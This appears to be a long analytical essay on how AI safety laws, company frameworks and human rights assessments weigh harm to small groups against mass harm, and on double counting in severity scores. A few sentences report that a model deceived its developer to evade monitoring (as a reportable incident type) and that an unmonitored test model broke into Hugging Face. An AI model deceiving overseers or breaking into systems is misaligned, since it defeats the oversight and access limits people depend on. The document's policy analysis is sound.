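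California and New York set a high threshold for the risks a developer must plan for, but a much lower one for certain events it must report. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and two of the four kinds require only "death or bodily injury", so one injured person is enough. These two are loss of control of a model and the theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A third kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York.

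### How the EU decides which uses are high-risk

Incident thresholds apply after something has gone wrong, but the AI Act also lists high-risk uses that carry duties before any harm happens. Under Article 7 of the official 2024 text from the Council of the European Union, the Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of the eight areas already on the list, such as employment, policing or essential services. The new use must also pose a risk at least as great as the uses already listed.

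To judge that risk, the Commission looks at the potential extent of the harm, in particular its intensity and its ability to affect multiple persons "or to disproportionately affect a ...". The "or" means that a harm can be extensive either because it reaches many people or because it falls disproportionately on one group. Intensity is a separate consideration. The wording is close to the European Parliament's draft definition of "significant risk".

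Several other criteria favour small groups. The Commission must consider whether people depend on the system's result and cannot reasonably opt out, and whether they are vulnerable or have much less power than the organisation using the system. It must also consider how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

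Case A meets nearly all of these criteria. The families depended on their benefits, had no other welfare office to use, and could not easily get their homes back. The shoppers in Case B can get a refund or use another shop, and a shopping assistant would probably fall outside the eight areas.

Article 7 doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission could still decide that a group was too small to justify a new entry. The criteria also apply to whole categories of use and can't rank two incidents.

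### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI says it sets a high threshold so that the gravest risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. This argument is reasonable when the response is burdensome. If a model reaches the "Critical" level for biological or cyber capabilities, OpenAI must stop developing it until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks. If every wrongful loss of a home could trigger measures like these, the company would either stop work constantly or start ignoring its own rules.

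Filing a report is much less burdensome, so the same argument does little to justify a high reporting threshold. California's legislature seems to have taken this view when it required some incidents to be reported if they injure even one person.

Numerical thresholds are also clearer. DLA Piper notes that many terms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the confusion. By contrast, people can tell whether a death toll exceeds 50 without debating how serious the harm is. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) likewise want thresholds specific enough for different evaluators of the same model to reach the same conclusion.

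But one death is as easy to count as 51, so clarity is a reason to use countable harms but not a reason to choose a particular number. Developers also can't apply the number precisely in advance, because no one can tell whether a future cyberattack on a hospital would kill 45 people or 55. The law's other tests, such as whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", require judgment too.

The last argument is that a law on catastrophes can leave out smaller harms, such as wrongful evictions, because other laws deal with them. New York's legislature wrote something like this into the RAISE Act, which says that its duties add to those under other laws and do not replace them. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals are about bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in dealing with catastrophic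 harm.

### Between the regimes

Leaving localised harms to other laws works only if those laws cover the harms that catastrophe laws exclude. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but stays below both of SB 53's thresholds.

The conditions on conduct exclude more harms. Suppose people who speak a rare language use a frontier model for medical advice, and its translation errors cause 12 fatal overdoses over a year. These deaths would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk because they are too few and do not come from a single incident. But even 60 deaths on one day would not qualify, because bad advice is neither weapons assistance nor an autonomous crime, and the model has not escaped anyone's control. The deaths would not count as a critical safety incident either. Relatives might be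 able to sue if they found out what caused the deaths, but neither state's frontier law would require the developer to report the deaths to anyone.

The single-incident requirement also means that deaths from separate incidents are not added together. A hundred attacks that each killed five people would cause 500 deaths, but they would not count as a catastrophe unless a regulator treated them as a single event.

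Small harms can also be early signs of large ones. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was far less severe than "thousands" of deaths, yet it was one of the two events that led the company to rewrite its framework. OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, so it had not been monitoring it. A developer that studied only harms above its threshold would have learned nothing from the break-in.

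In a related recommendation, Raman and colleagues say that small improvements in a model's dangerous capabilities should prompt a broader or deeper search for danger. They advise against treating every detectable improvement as intolerable, since that would discourage developers from looking.

This argument applies to only some victims, though. An injury that shows a loss of control deserves attention because the next one could be much worse. But an error that could only ever affect one language minority is not a sign of a coming catastrophe, so its victims need a rule that counts the harm for its own sake.

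### A wider definition that still counts deaths and dollars

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* is a useful test of how far a broader approach goes, because it was meant to correct the narrow focus on catastrophe. The first draft, in November 2024, defined intolerable risks only for malicious uses of advanced capabilities. Discrimination, toxic content, socioeconomic disruption and other risks were added after workshops with outside experts. The paper argues that concentrating on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities draws attention away from current hazards, and that thresholds should address small harms that compound as well as single disasters.

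However, they suggest measuring severity on graded scales much like those in the expert survey. Their example for deaths has bands of 0 to 10, 11 to 100, and so on up to 10 million. For property damage, the range is from $1 million to many billions of dollars. Case A, with no deaths, would be in the same band as an accident that killed ten people. The families' $900,000 in losses would fall below the property range, even if lost benefits counted as property. Case B's $10 million would fall within it.

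Raman and colleagues call for qualitative assessments alongside these numbers, including of harm to fundamental rights, and for developers to consult vulnerable groups. They also note that society might tolerate quite different risks if it measured quality of life instead of lives lost. Measuring quality of life would give Case A considerably more weight. But the outcomes they most want to prevent are "systemic, widespread, or have far-reaching consequences", and their example of intolerable discrimination involves large numbers of people, so listing discrimination as a risk does not by itself cover discrimination against a few people.

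### Which rules would catch Case A?

Suppose first that the welfare agency is in the EU.

| Rule | Would it catch Case A? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | No | No deaths or injuries, and no listed conduct |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | No | No bodily injury, stolen weights or loss of control |
| OpenAI, both frameworks | No | Far below either threshold |
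| AI Act, "systemic risk" | Almost certainly not | One agency's system, with no spread at scale |
| AI Act, "serious incident" | Perhaps | Depends on whether 240 people are "a large scale" |
| AI Act, high-risk list | Yes | Decisions on public benefits are already on it |
| OECD, "serious AI incident" | Probably | A serious violation of human rights, but no legal duty follows |

The families' strongest protection is the high-risk list, which applies regardless of how many people a system harms. It already includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The supplier will have to manage risks and provide for human oversight, and the agency will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using the system. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027. Until then, the families would have to rely on older laws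 about discrimination, data protection and welfare.

In Europe, the division of labour is a fair reply on paper, and it will be a better one in practice once the duties begin. Its weak point is incident reporting. If the Commission keeps "on a large scale" in its final guidance, a supplier could comply with every rule for high-risk systems, discover that its model had wrongly cut off 60 families, and still have an argument for not reporting it as a serious incident.

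Suppose the agency is in California. Lowering the state's catastrophe threshold from 50 people to one would make no difference to the families, because nobody died or was physically injured, the agency's model is probably far too small to be a frontier model, and wrongly stopping a payment is not on the list of conduct.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that the government must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments, and anti-discrimination law might also help the families. But a family that won its hearing would get back only its own money, and the right to a hearing would not oblige the agency to check whether the model had made the same mistake about the other 59.

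## How do human rights assessments keep gravity and numbers apart?

Companies and public bodies use human rights assessments to find and prevent harm to people. Assessors record the number of victims separately from what happened to each one. This follows from the idea that a right belongs to a person, so one victim is enough for a violation. A court can restore one family's benefits, for example, without knowing how many other families lost theirs.

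### One characteristic is enough

Most of these assessments take their criteria from the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. In the commentary to Principle 14, the United Nations tells companies to judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale means how severe the harm is to each person, scope means the number of people affected, and an irremediable impact is one that cannot be reversed. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it returns the victims to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.

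The commentary does not specify whether an impact must have all three characteristics to be severe. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a United Nations interpretive guide prepared with the principles' author, John Ruggie, states that one can be enough. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework likewise defines an impact as severe based on "one or more" of the three.

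Case A, the 60 families who lost their benefits and then their homes, passes this test on scale alone. The rights that companies must respect include social security and an adequate standard of living, which covers housing and forbids forced evictions. The result would be the same for six families, or for one. (The principles address companies, so in Case A they would apply to the firm that supplied the model. Human rights treaties bind the agency directly, because it is part of the state.)

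The test also covers a case missing from the anchors of the 2026 expert survey, which had no level for 30 innocent people jailed because of a faulty face-recognition system. Arbitrary and prolonged detention is on the United Nations' list of "gross" human rights abuses, the worst category, and having only 30 victims would not rule the case out. Other violations can also count as gross if they are grave and systematic, for example because they either happen on a large scale or target a particular group.

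Case B, in which 2 million shoppers lost $5 each, may not reach the test. An adverse human rights impact has to remove or reduce someone's ability to enjoy a right, and for nearly everyone a $5 loss does neither. Scales that start from total losses don't have this filter. If the shopping assistant had instead published 2 million people's purchase histories, it would have interfered with their privacy, and the number of people affected could make that impact severe even if each exposure was fairly minor.

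Human rights assessments also give probability less weight than a risk matrix does. The United Nations advises companies that a low probability alone can't justify giving a severe impact lower priority, because severity must be the dominant factor.

### Which severe harm comes first?

One objection is that the UN criteria protect small groups only because they don't rank harms. If any one characteristic is enough to make a harm "severe", many different harms will qualify, and a company with 40 severe impacts will still have to decide which to address first.

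The severity label helps determine how elaborate a company's procedures must be. Ranking comes later, under Principle 24. When a company can't deal with every impact at once, the United Nations tells it to begin with those that are most severe or that would become impossible to remedy if it delayed. Severity at this stage is relative to the company's other impacts, but a risk of involvement in gross abuses always gets priority.

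The part about delay matters a lot for small groups. In the interpretive guide's example, unfairly dismissed workers may move away to find other jobs if the remedy takes too long, which makes it harder to reinstate them. An eviction also gets harder to undo. After six months, the family's old flat probably has a new tenant and the children may have changed schools, whereas a shopper who gets $5 back after six months has lost almost nothing by waiting. Case A would therefore come first even if Case B also counted as a severe impact.

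Other pairs of harms are harder to rank. Suppose a company's chatbot has leaked the medical records of 2 million people, and nobody can recall the copies. The leak and the evictions are both hard to undo, but the leak has more scope and the evictions arguably have more scale. The UN criteria include no rule for weighing scope against scale. This is partly deliberate, since international human rights law has no hierarchy of rights.

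The gap matters less because a company can't ignore the harm it ranks second. The United Nations treats priority only as the order in which a company addresses harms, and the company remains accountable for all its impacts, including those that are not severe. Under a threshold, by contrast, a developer may owe nothing to the victims of harms that fall below it. But a company with a fixed budget may still take years to reach the people it ranks low.

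### Shares of a group instead of headcounts

The UN criteria have no levels. In *Phase 3* of the Danish Institute for Human Rights' guidance on digital products and services, Kernell and Veiberg (2020) suggest three bands for each criterion, with A the most serious. The table shortens their descriptions.

| Band | Scope | Scale | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over 20% of the population in the area, or over 50% of an identifiable group | Possible death, or health effects that could greatly reduce quality of life or lifespan | Difficult or impossible to remedy |
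| B | Over 10% of the population, or 10% to 50% of a group | Loss of basic necessities such as education or livelihood, or harm to vital public services or to things a group values highly | Possible but not easy to remedy |
| C | Over 5% of the population, or under 10% of a group | Everything else | Easy to remedy |

The scope column is unusual because it contains no absolute numbers. Kernell and Veiberg explain why with the example of a messaging platform on which a harm reaches only 0.1% of users. If those users make up 25% of a religious minority, Kernell and Veiberg consider the 25% more relevant. In another example, three different harms each affect five people in every hundred, and the five are always women who defend human rights. This pattern may be a sign of persecution, but a headcount would hide it and make the harms look minor.

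For Case A, the scope band depends on the size of the language minority. If 400 of its members live in the area, the 240 victims are 60% of the group, which is band A. If 2,000 live there, the victims are 12%, which is band B. If 20,000 live there, they are 1.2%, which is band C. On scale, the families fit band B because they lost their livelihood, but a serious effect on their health would move them to A. Case B is band C for both scale and irremediability. Its scope depends on what "the population in the area" means. If it means a country of 60 million people, the 2 million shoppers are 3.3%, which is below the lowest threshold for a population. If it means the assistant's own users, and the fault reached most of them, the band is A.

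Unlike headcounts, shares require the assessor to choose a denominator. Kernell and Veiberg say that what counts as an identifiable group depends on context. An assessor could therefore raise the band for Case A by measuring the victims as a share of the language's speakers who receive benefits in one town, or lower it by using all speakers in the country. Shares also treat a quarter of a village and a quarter of a nation alike. They are good evidence that a harm falls unfairly on one group, but a poor measure of the total harm. Reporting both the share and the headcount would avoid most of these problems.

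Kernell and Veiberg give no formula for combining the three letters into one rating. Their worked example is an algorithm that helps judges with sentencing by predicting whether a defendant will flee or reoffend. Defendants can't appeal the algorithm's scores.

- **Scope is B.** The algorithm may harm few people in absolute terms, but they are mainly Indigenous people.
- **Scale is A.** The algorithm affects the right to a fair trial, and its effect on Indigenous defendants is discriminatory.
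- **Irremediability is B.** A court can correct a sentence but can't give back lost years of family life.

They conclude in a few sentences that the impact "might be considered" of high severity. The A band for scale, read strictly, describes death and damage to health, not unfair trials, so even here they rely more on judgment than on its wording.

Two further rules in the guidance favour small groups. A company should consider likelihood only after severity, and only when it has too many severe potential impacts to handle at once. It also may not offset harm with benefits elsewhere. Even if the model from the welfare agency's supplier had sped up payments to a million other households, that would not lower the rating of the evictions.

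### HUDERIA has variables but no formula

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the most detailed official method for assessing AI's effects on human rights. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines a methodology that the Council's Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025 with supporting resources approved a year later. Public bodies and companies can use it voluntarily. The method has four parts, which users may reorder or adopt separately.

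The first part is a context-based risk analysis. A project team describes the system and the people it could affect, then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that tend to accompany harm but need not cause it. The team examines where the system will be applied (the sector may have a history of discrimination, for example), how developers design and build it, and how the organisation will deploy it. The team then maps the possible impacts on each right and each group, and makes a first estimate of severity and probability.

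In the triage step that follows, the team decides how much more assessment the system needs and whether to build it at all. If the impacts look insignificant or unlikely, the team can stop the assessment. This avoids burdening harmless systems, but it is risky for small groups because consultation usually comes after triage. A team that wrongly dismisses an impact may never speak to the people who could have corrected the mistake.

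The second part is stakeholder engagement. The Council of Europe recommends considering the views of people who are disproportionately at risk, particularly vulnerable to the harm, or least able to influence how the system works. Team members also reflect on how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. In Case A, an agency that consulted the language minority might have learned that many families could not read its letters and so would miss the deadline to contest a decision. But engagement is optional, and the organisation chooses its form.

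In the third part, the team assesses four variables. The Council of Europe doesn't divide them into levels. It provides definitions and questions:

| Variable | What the team considers |
|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm would be, who would suffer it most gravely, and why |
| Scope | How many people it would affect and for how long, and what share of each group |
| Reversibility | How much effort it would take to restore people to their earlier situation, which can differ between groups |
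| Probability | How likely the harm is, from data, expert judgment and knowledge of the context |

The Council of Europe calls the share of a group that a system harms the group's "level of exposure". In its example, which is close to Case A, people of low socio-economic status may have high exposure to a model that allocates public benefits. "Scope" in HUDERIA therefore includes duration and exposure as well as the number of people affected. During the first part, it also includes the victims' vulnerability.

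The fourth part is a plan for preventing harm and providing remedies. The severity and probability of each impact guide the order of work.

The Alan Turing Institute's 2022 proposal, from which HUDERIA grew, contained a scoring formula, but the adopted text prescribes none. Teams may combine the variables using numbers, a risk matrix, written rules or qualitative judgment, and either the authorities or the team itself chooses the method. The Council of Europe adds only that a method for human rights may take into account "low scope and high gravity effects" as well as the reverse. These are the general forms of Case A and Case B, and very few official documents on AI mention both together. However, the sentence does not rank them, and taking them into account is optional.

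A footnote further weakens this protection. It defines severity as a combination of scale, scope and reversibility, and cites the UN Guiding Principles as one of its sources. But under the UN principles, one of these characteristics can be enough to make a harm severe. A team that takes "combination" literally could average the three, and the small number of people affected in Case A (240) would then lower the harm's severity rating. HUDERIA's definition allows this reading but doesn't require it.

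Critics could object that this much discretion lets an agency reach whatever rating suits it. The Council of Europe allows this flexibility because countries, sectors and organisations differ in their laws, needs and capacity. A fixed formula would probably have its own errors, which every user would then repeat. Recording the variables separately also makes a rating easier to challenge. If a welfare agency writes "scale: loss of home; scope: 240 people, 60% of the local minority" and then rates the impact as low, an outsider can see which judgment to dispute, which an overall score of 2 wouldn't show. This helps only if the agency publishes its record, which HUDERIA encourages but, as voluntary guidance, can't enforce.

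### Moving the headcount into likelihood

The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has a model for AI that does specify how to combine the inputs, and it counts the number of people at risk under likelihood rather than severity. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, summarise the two components of severity as the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome and reverse it. The components of likelihood are the probability of the adverse consequences and exposure, which here means the potential number of people at risk rather than a share of a group, as it does in HUDERIA.

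An assessor works through the model in stages:

1. Rate each of the four components on a scale with four levels. An even number of levels leaves no middle option to retreat to.
2. Look up gravity and effort in one table to get severity, and probability and exposure in another to get likelihood.
3. Look up severity and likelihood in a third table to get the overall impact on one right.
4. Repeat for every right the system might affect, and plot the results on a radial chart, with one spoke for each right.
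5. Choose measures to reduce the harm, then rate what remains.

The chart never adds the rights together, so a small effect on free expression can't dilute a large one on housing.

Case A rates high on severity because losing a home on a false accusation is grave and takes great effort to reverse. But the small number of people affected can still lower its likelihood rating. Suppose an assessor is nearly certain that the welfare model will wrongly cut off about 240 people. Probability is very high, but exposure is low, so the combined likelihood can be lower than for an equally probable harm to millions. A reader who sees only "medium likelihood" can't tell whether there is a 50% chance of harm to a whole city or a near certainty of harm to 60 families.

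This arrangement differs from ordinary usage, in which likelihood is the chance that something happens, but it keeps the number of people affected out of the severity rating. An assessor who wants to follow the UN approach, in which severity dominates, can set priorities by the severity rating from step 2.

Mantelero accepts that most of these ratings have to be expert judgments that place a risk within a range, rather than exact measurements. The experts are supposed to base them on case law, legal literature and the decisions of bodies such as data protection authorities. There is plenty of case law on a familiar harm such as wrongful eviction, but there may be none on a new kind of harm to a small group.

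### What the EU's AI Act requires

HUDERIA and the Danish guidance are voluntary, and Mantelero's model is a scholar's proposal. Article 27 of the AI Act makes a fundamental rights impact assessment compulsory for some organisations that use high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Article 27 will cover the welfare agency in Case A once the postponed duties begin, if the agency is in the EU.

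Before first using a system, the organisation must describe how it will use it, for how long and how often. It must list the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what will happen if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national regulator of the results. The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire. National bodies have published models of their own, among them the Dutch government in 2021 and the Catalan data protection authority in 2025.

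Article 27 is useful for small groups because it requires the organisation to consider groups. It also has no "large scale" requirement, unlike the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents. An agency that knew its claimants included a language minority would struggle to justify an assessment that left the minority out.

But the article has no scale for severity either, and no rule for deciding which risk comes first. An agency could write that its model might wrongly stop some payments, add that claimants can appeal, and submit the form without judging how bad a wrongful stop would be. Malgieri and Santos regard this as a general fault of EU digital law. The AI Act, the data protection regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act all require assessments of risks to fundamental rights, each in different words. Malgieri and Santos argue that without workable criteria for measuring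 those risks, most strategies that depend on the assessments are meaningless.

### Is "gravity" just another word for severity?

Malgieri and Santos also criticize the assessment models for defining severity in circular terms. In these models, the severity of an eviction depends on the gravity of its impact, and gravity depends on intensity, seriousness or magnitude, which are synonyms for severity. Their criticism covers Mantelero, among others, who breaks gravity down into intensity, consequences and duration. Malgieri and Santos consider those elements important but not concrete enough to apply.

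The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the UN criteria, which define "scale" as gravity, and to HUDERIA, which defines it as seriousness. Rating gravity separately from the number of people affected protects a small group only if assessors can say what gravity is. The Danish bands partly avoid this criticism because they mention death, health and livelihood.

Some lawyers would go further and deny that anyone can measure harm to a right. In their view, a right is either respected or violated, and a violation needs no proof of damage. They object that scoring a violation from 1 to 5 treats human dignity as an asset that can lose some of its value. Their view also reflects a practical worry, raised in the expert survey, that assessors who insist on numbers will overlook whatever is hard to measure.

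Malgieri and Santos reply by separating violations from interferences. A violation is a yes-or-no matter, but an interference with a right can be slight or extreme. Staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes a little with that person's private life. Filming them there interferes more, filming them through a living-room window more still, and filming them in the toilet is near the extreme. At some point on this scale, a court will find a violation. European courts already reason this way. The EU's Court of Justice has held that judges must assess some limits on privacy by "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

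That answers the claim that rights have no degrees. It is weaker support for ranking one group's harm against another's, because a court usually weighs an interference against the public interest that might justify it, on the facts of a particular case. An assessor has to compare Case A with Case B, often before either has happened.

Malgieri and Santos propose replacing the synonyms with a list of more specific parameters in three tiers. Each is rated low, medium or high.

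In the first tier, an assessor looks at the legal breach and considers whether the law marks it as serious, whether it is reversible, how long it lasts, how widely it extends and how many rules it infringes. The GDPR, for example, allows fines of up to €10 million for some infringements and €20 million for others, which is evidence of how lawmakers rank them. A breach also counts as more serious when one side owes the other a duty of care, as a public administration does. Case A would rate higher for that reason, and because the agency may have broken both welfare law and discrimination law.

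The second tier covers how society as a whole, the group concerned and the individual perceive the breach. These perceptions can differ sharply when the group is a small minority. Much of the public might regard a few wrongly stopped payments as an acceptable consequence of catching fraud. The minority might see them as the latest in a long series of official insults, and an affected parent might feel fear or humiliation that neither the public nor the minority would guess. An assessor who surveyed only the general public would record the majority's indifference as low severity.

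However, Malgieri and Santos acknowledge that prejudice and misinformation can distort perceptions. Kernell and Veiberg advise assessors to consider perceptions without treating them as decisive, because people can be wrong about whether a platform has harmed them or unaware that it has. For example, someone may feel safe even though their "anonymous" data is easy to trace.

The third tier is the effect on people's lives. It covers money, time, physical and mental health, lost opportunities and social standing, as well as how reversible the change is and how many people it reaches. Malgieri and Santos note that the same financial loss affects people differently depending on their income and savings. A total, like the one in the 2026 anchors, doesn't show these differences. Malgieri and Santos expect regulators to be more concerned about a breach that affects many people, but they treat the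 number of people as one parameter among many and reject any simple calculation that would combine the parameters.

The list is a clear improvement on "gravity", because an assessor can find out whether a family lost income, time or a school place. But it is still partly circular, because the GDPR provision that Malgieri and Santos cite as a source of legal criteria itself refers to the "gravity" of an infringement. The list also has no severity anchors, because they don't define low, medium and high for each parameter. Two assessors could agree on everything that happened to the 60 families and still disagree about whether the severity was medium or high.

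## How does the same harm get counted twice?

Double counting means letting the same fact, such as the number of victims, raise an overall rating through two inputs. Assessors who agree on every fact can still reach different ratings if one of them double counts. Each input may be sensible on its own and the arithmetic correct, because the error appears only when someone adds or multiplies the inputs.

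The UK government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* warns that public sector decisions are particularly prone to double counting. Officials want to show how a decision affects different parts of the population, so they can easily record one impact several times and give it too much weight.

### The rule against overlapping criteria

The manual comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that helps people choose between options that differ in several respects, such as cost, safety and speed. Analysts have had a rule against double counting since at least the 1970s. *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, 1977) says the attributes that describe each option should be "relevant, inclusive, nonoverlapping, and operational". *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies* (Marttunen, Haag and colleagues) finds the same condition in several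 textbooks, including Keeney and Raiffa's own, and calls it non-redundancy. *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions* (Franco and Montibeller, 2010) says that no two objectives should measure the same concern.

Suppose a framework rates harm with a weighted sum, giving a third of the weight each to per-person severity, number affected and "societal reach". If assessors judge reach by counting people, the headcount gets two-thirds of the weight, though the designers meant it to have one-third. If the framework multiplies its inputs instead, the headcount is in effect squared.

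Even specialists count the same thing more than once. A review of scoring models for rare-disease medicines, *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, describes one model with separate criteria for clinical effectiveness, health benefits and cost-effectiveness, so a drug that works well gains points on all three. Another model includes cost-effectiveness, budget impact and annual cost per patient, so an expensive drug can lose points three times for the same price.

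### Headcount in both severity and scale

In AI frameworks, the easiest mistake is to use a severity anchor that contains a headcount and then add a separate score for scale. Suppose both scores equal 1 + log10(deaths), so that each tenfold rise in deaths adds one level, and the framework multiplies them:

| Deaths | Severity score | Scale score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
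| 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

No one in the largest accident is worse off than anyone in the smallest. Counting the extra deaths once would double the score from 2 to 4, but counting them twice quadruples it to 8.

Double counting steepens the scale by accident, and only for headcount. The severity of each person's harm still counts only once, so it loses weight relative to the number of people harmed. A defender could reply that 1,000 deaths are 100 times as many as 10, so even a fourfold difference is too small. That may be right, but it is an argument for a steeper scale, which designers could choose openly.

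The anchors in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* could lead to this double counting, because many of them refer to numbers of people or total losses. The experts in that survey did not count anyone twice this way, because they gave no separate score for scale. A company would count people twice if it copied the anchors into a worksheet with its own column for scale. The graded death bands that Raman and colleagues suggest could cause the same problem.

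This double counting can reverse a ranking. On the anchors alone, an accident that kills 200 people is level 4, and Case B, in which 2 million shoppers lose $5 each, is level 3. Multiplying each level by a scale score of 1 + log10(people affected) gives the accident 4 × 3.3, or about 13, and Case B 3 × 7.3, or about 22. The number of shoppers had already raised Case B from level 1 to level 3, and the scale score counts them again.

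### Group size inside the likelihood

The likelihood can also include the number of people exposed. Suppose 1,000 people each face an independent 0.001 chance of injury. The expected number of victims, meaning the average over many repetitions, is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The chance that at least one person gets hurt is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 0.632. This probability already rises with the size of the group, so an assessor who uses it as the likelihood and multiplies it by 1,000 counts the group size twice and gets 632 expected victims instead of one.

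The size of the error depends on the size of the group:

| People exposed | Expected victims | Chance of at least one | Chance × people exposed | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 | 632 | 632 times |
| 100,000 | 100 | Almost 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 times |

For small groups, the harm is overstated by a factor roughly equal to the number of people. As the group grows, that factor levels off at 1 divided by each person's risk, or 1,000 in this example. The mistake therefore overstates a harm that threatens a large population far more than a localised one.

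The same multiplication is correct when the harm affects everyone at once. If a single fault has a 0.001 chance of injuring all 1,000 people and otherwise injures nobody, then 0.001 × 1,000 correctly gives one expected victim. The assessor has to know whether the likelihood is one person's chance of being a victim (individual risk), the chance that anyone is a victim, or the chance of an event that harms the whole group at once (a form of societal risk).

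Estimating likelihood from past incident reports raises a similar problem. A chatbot with a million users will generate more reports than one with a thousand, even if the risk to each user is the same. Multiplying the number of reports by the number of users counts the users twice. Mantelero's model, which puts the number of people at risk under likelihood, avoids this as long as assessors rate the gravity of harm to one person.

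Counting a likelihood twice can also push a rating down. *AI Harmonics* (2025) defines AI risk as the probability that a system will fail or that someone will exploit it, multiplied by the expected impact of that event. This works if "expected impact" means the average harm once the event has happened. But statisticians often use "expected" for a figure that already includes the event's probability. If there is a 10% chance that 50 people will lose their homes, the expected number who lose them is 5, and an assessor who multiplies by 10% again gets 0.5. The error is larger for rarer harms. At a 1% chance, the second multiplication makes the rating 100 times too low.

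### One injury under several kinds of harm

One incident can cause several types of harm, so, as MIT notes, counts in its AI Incident Tracker overlap across categories. The overlap becomes a problem only when someone adds up the scores, because the same incident is then counted more than once.

The tracker's data export makes it tempting to add the severity levels. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), the tracker rates ten kinds of harm along three pathways: direct, indirect (secondary effects) and inferred (additional ratings deduced from information about the incident). That makes 30 severity columns for each of about 1,500 incidents. Instead of adding the levels, the paper treats them as ordered groups and uses the number of ratings in each.

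Suppose an analyst adds severity levels together, using the anchors from the 2026 survey. A chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and one patient goes to hospital. The analyst enters the injury as both direct physical harm (level 2) and inferred physical harm (level 2), and the hospital bill as indirect financial harm (level 1), for a total of 5. In another incident a patient dies, but the only report is two sentences long, and the analyst enters only direct physical harm (level 3). The injury outranks the death, mostly because somebody described it more fully. The bill is a further loss and could reasonably count, but the second entry for the injury adds no new fact.

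A harm can also be counted twice when one category contains another. *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making* (Marsh, IJzerman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two scales for psoriatic arthritis treatments. One records the share of patients whose symptoms improve by 20%, and the other the share who improve by 50%. Anyone who reaches the 50% mark has also passed the 20% mark. If 60 patients in 100 reach the 20% mark and 40 of those also reach the 50% mark, adding the scales gives 100, as though every patient had improved. An assessor would make the same mistake by adding the numbers for "people injured" and "people hospitalised" on an AI incident form.

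### The individual, the group and society

Many frameworks classify a harm by who suffers it as well as by what kind of harm it is. *AI Harmonics* defines stakeholders as individuals, groups or entities that an AI system affects directly or indirectly. Suppose a framework adds separate scores for harm to individuals, to groups and to society. For the 60 evicted families in Case A, an assessor might enter 3 for the 240 individuals, 3 for their language minority and 3 for society. If the second and third scores refer to the same lost homes as the first, the total of 9 counts the same evictions three times.

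This kind of double counting can favour a small group. The shoppers in Case B share no identity, so an assessor would probably leave their group score blank. The families' extra points depend on whether anybody has given the victims a collective name, so sixty unrelated families could lose just as much and get fewer points. This is a reason not to keep the extra points, even for someone who thinks the families deserve a higher rating.

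An assessor can score a further harm to the group itself without counting the same harm twice. Suppose the evicted families move to other towns and the minority's only school closes for lack of pupils. Neighbours who kept their own homes lose the school, and the evicted families lose a community as well as a home. If the 240 victims had been strangers scattered across a city, the same evictions could have happened without any school closing. A group score for the break-up of the community therefore covers harm that the individual scores leave out. Discrimination against the minority is also a separate wrong, which an assessor can rate without rating the evictions again.

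An assessor can report the same harm in two ways, as long as it counts only once in the decision. For example, transport officials sometimes report both the number of accidents a scheme would prevent and the money it would save on accidents. The UK government accepts this in *Multi-criteria analysis* because both figures can help people understand the decision, but it tells officials to remove any overlap before they use the figures to choose between schemes.

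### Vulnerability as gravity and as a weight

An assessor can rate a financial loss as more severe per person when the victims are poor. If the framework then applies a separate weight for vulnerable victims, poverty raises the rating twice.

AIRA-F, a proposed scoring system for the health risks of AI, is a good place to look for this error because it has both kinds of input. The physician who designed it describes the framework in *Looking for feedback on proposed AI health risk scoring* as purely heuristic and asks specialists to criticise or even rework it. The first draft added seven weighted scores, one of them for vulnerable populations. The later version, the *AIRA Health Score Calculator*, rates physical harm from 0 to 4 and mental harm from 0 to 3, then adjusts the result with multipliers. The multiplier for vulnerability depends on the tool's intended audience:

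- 0.8 for a small, closed group of users
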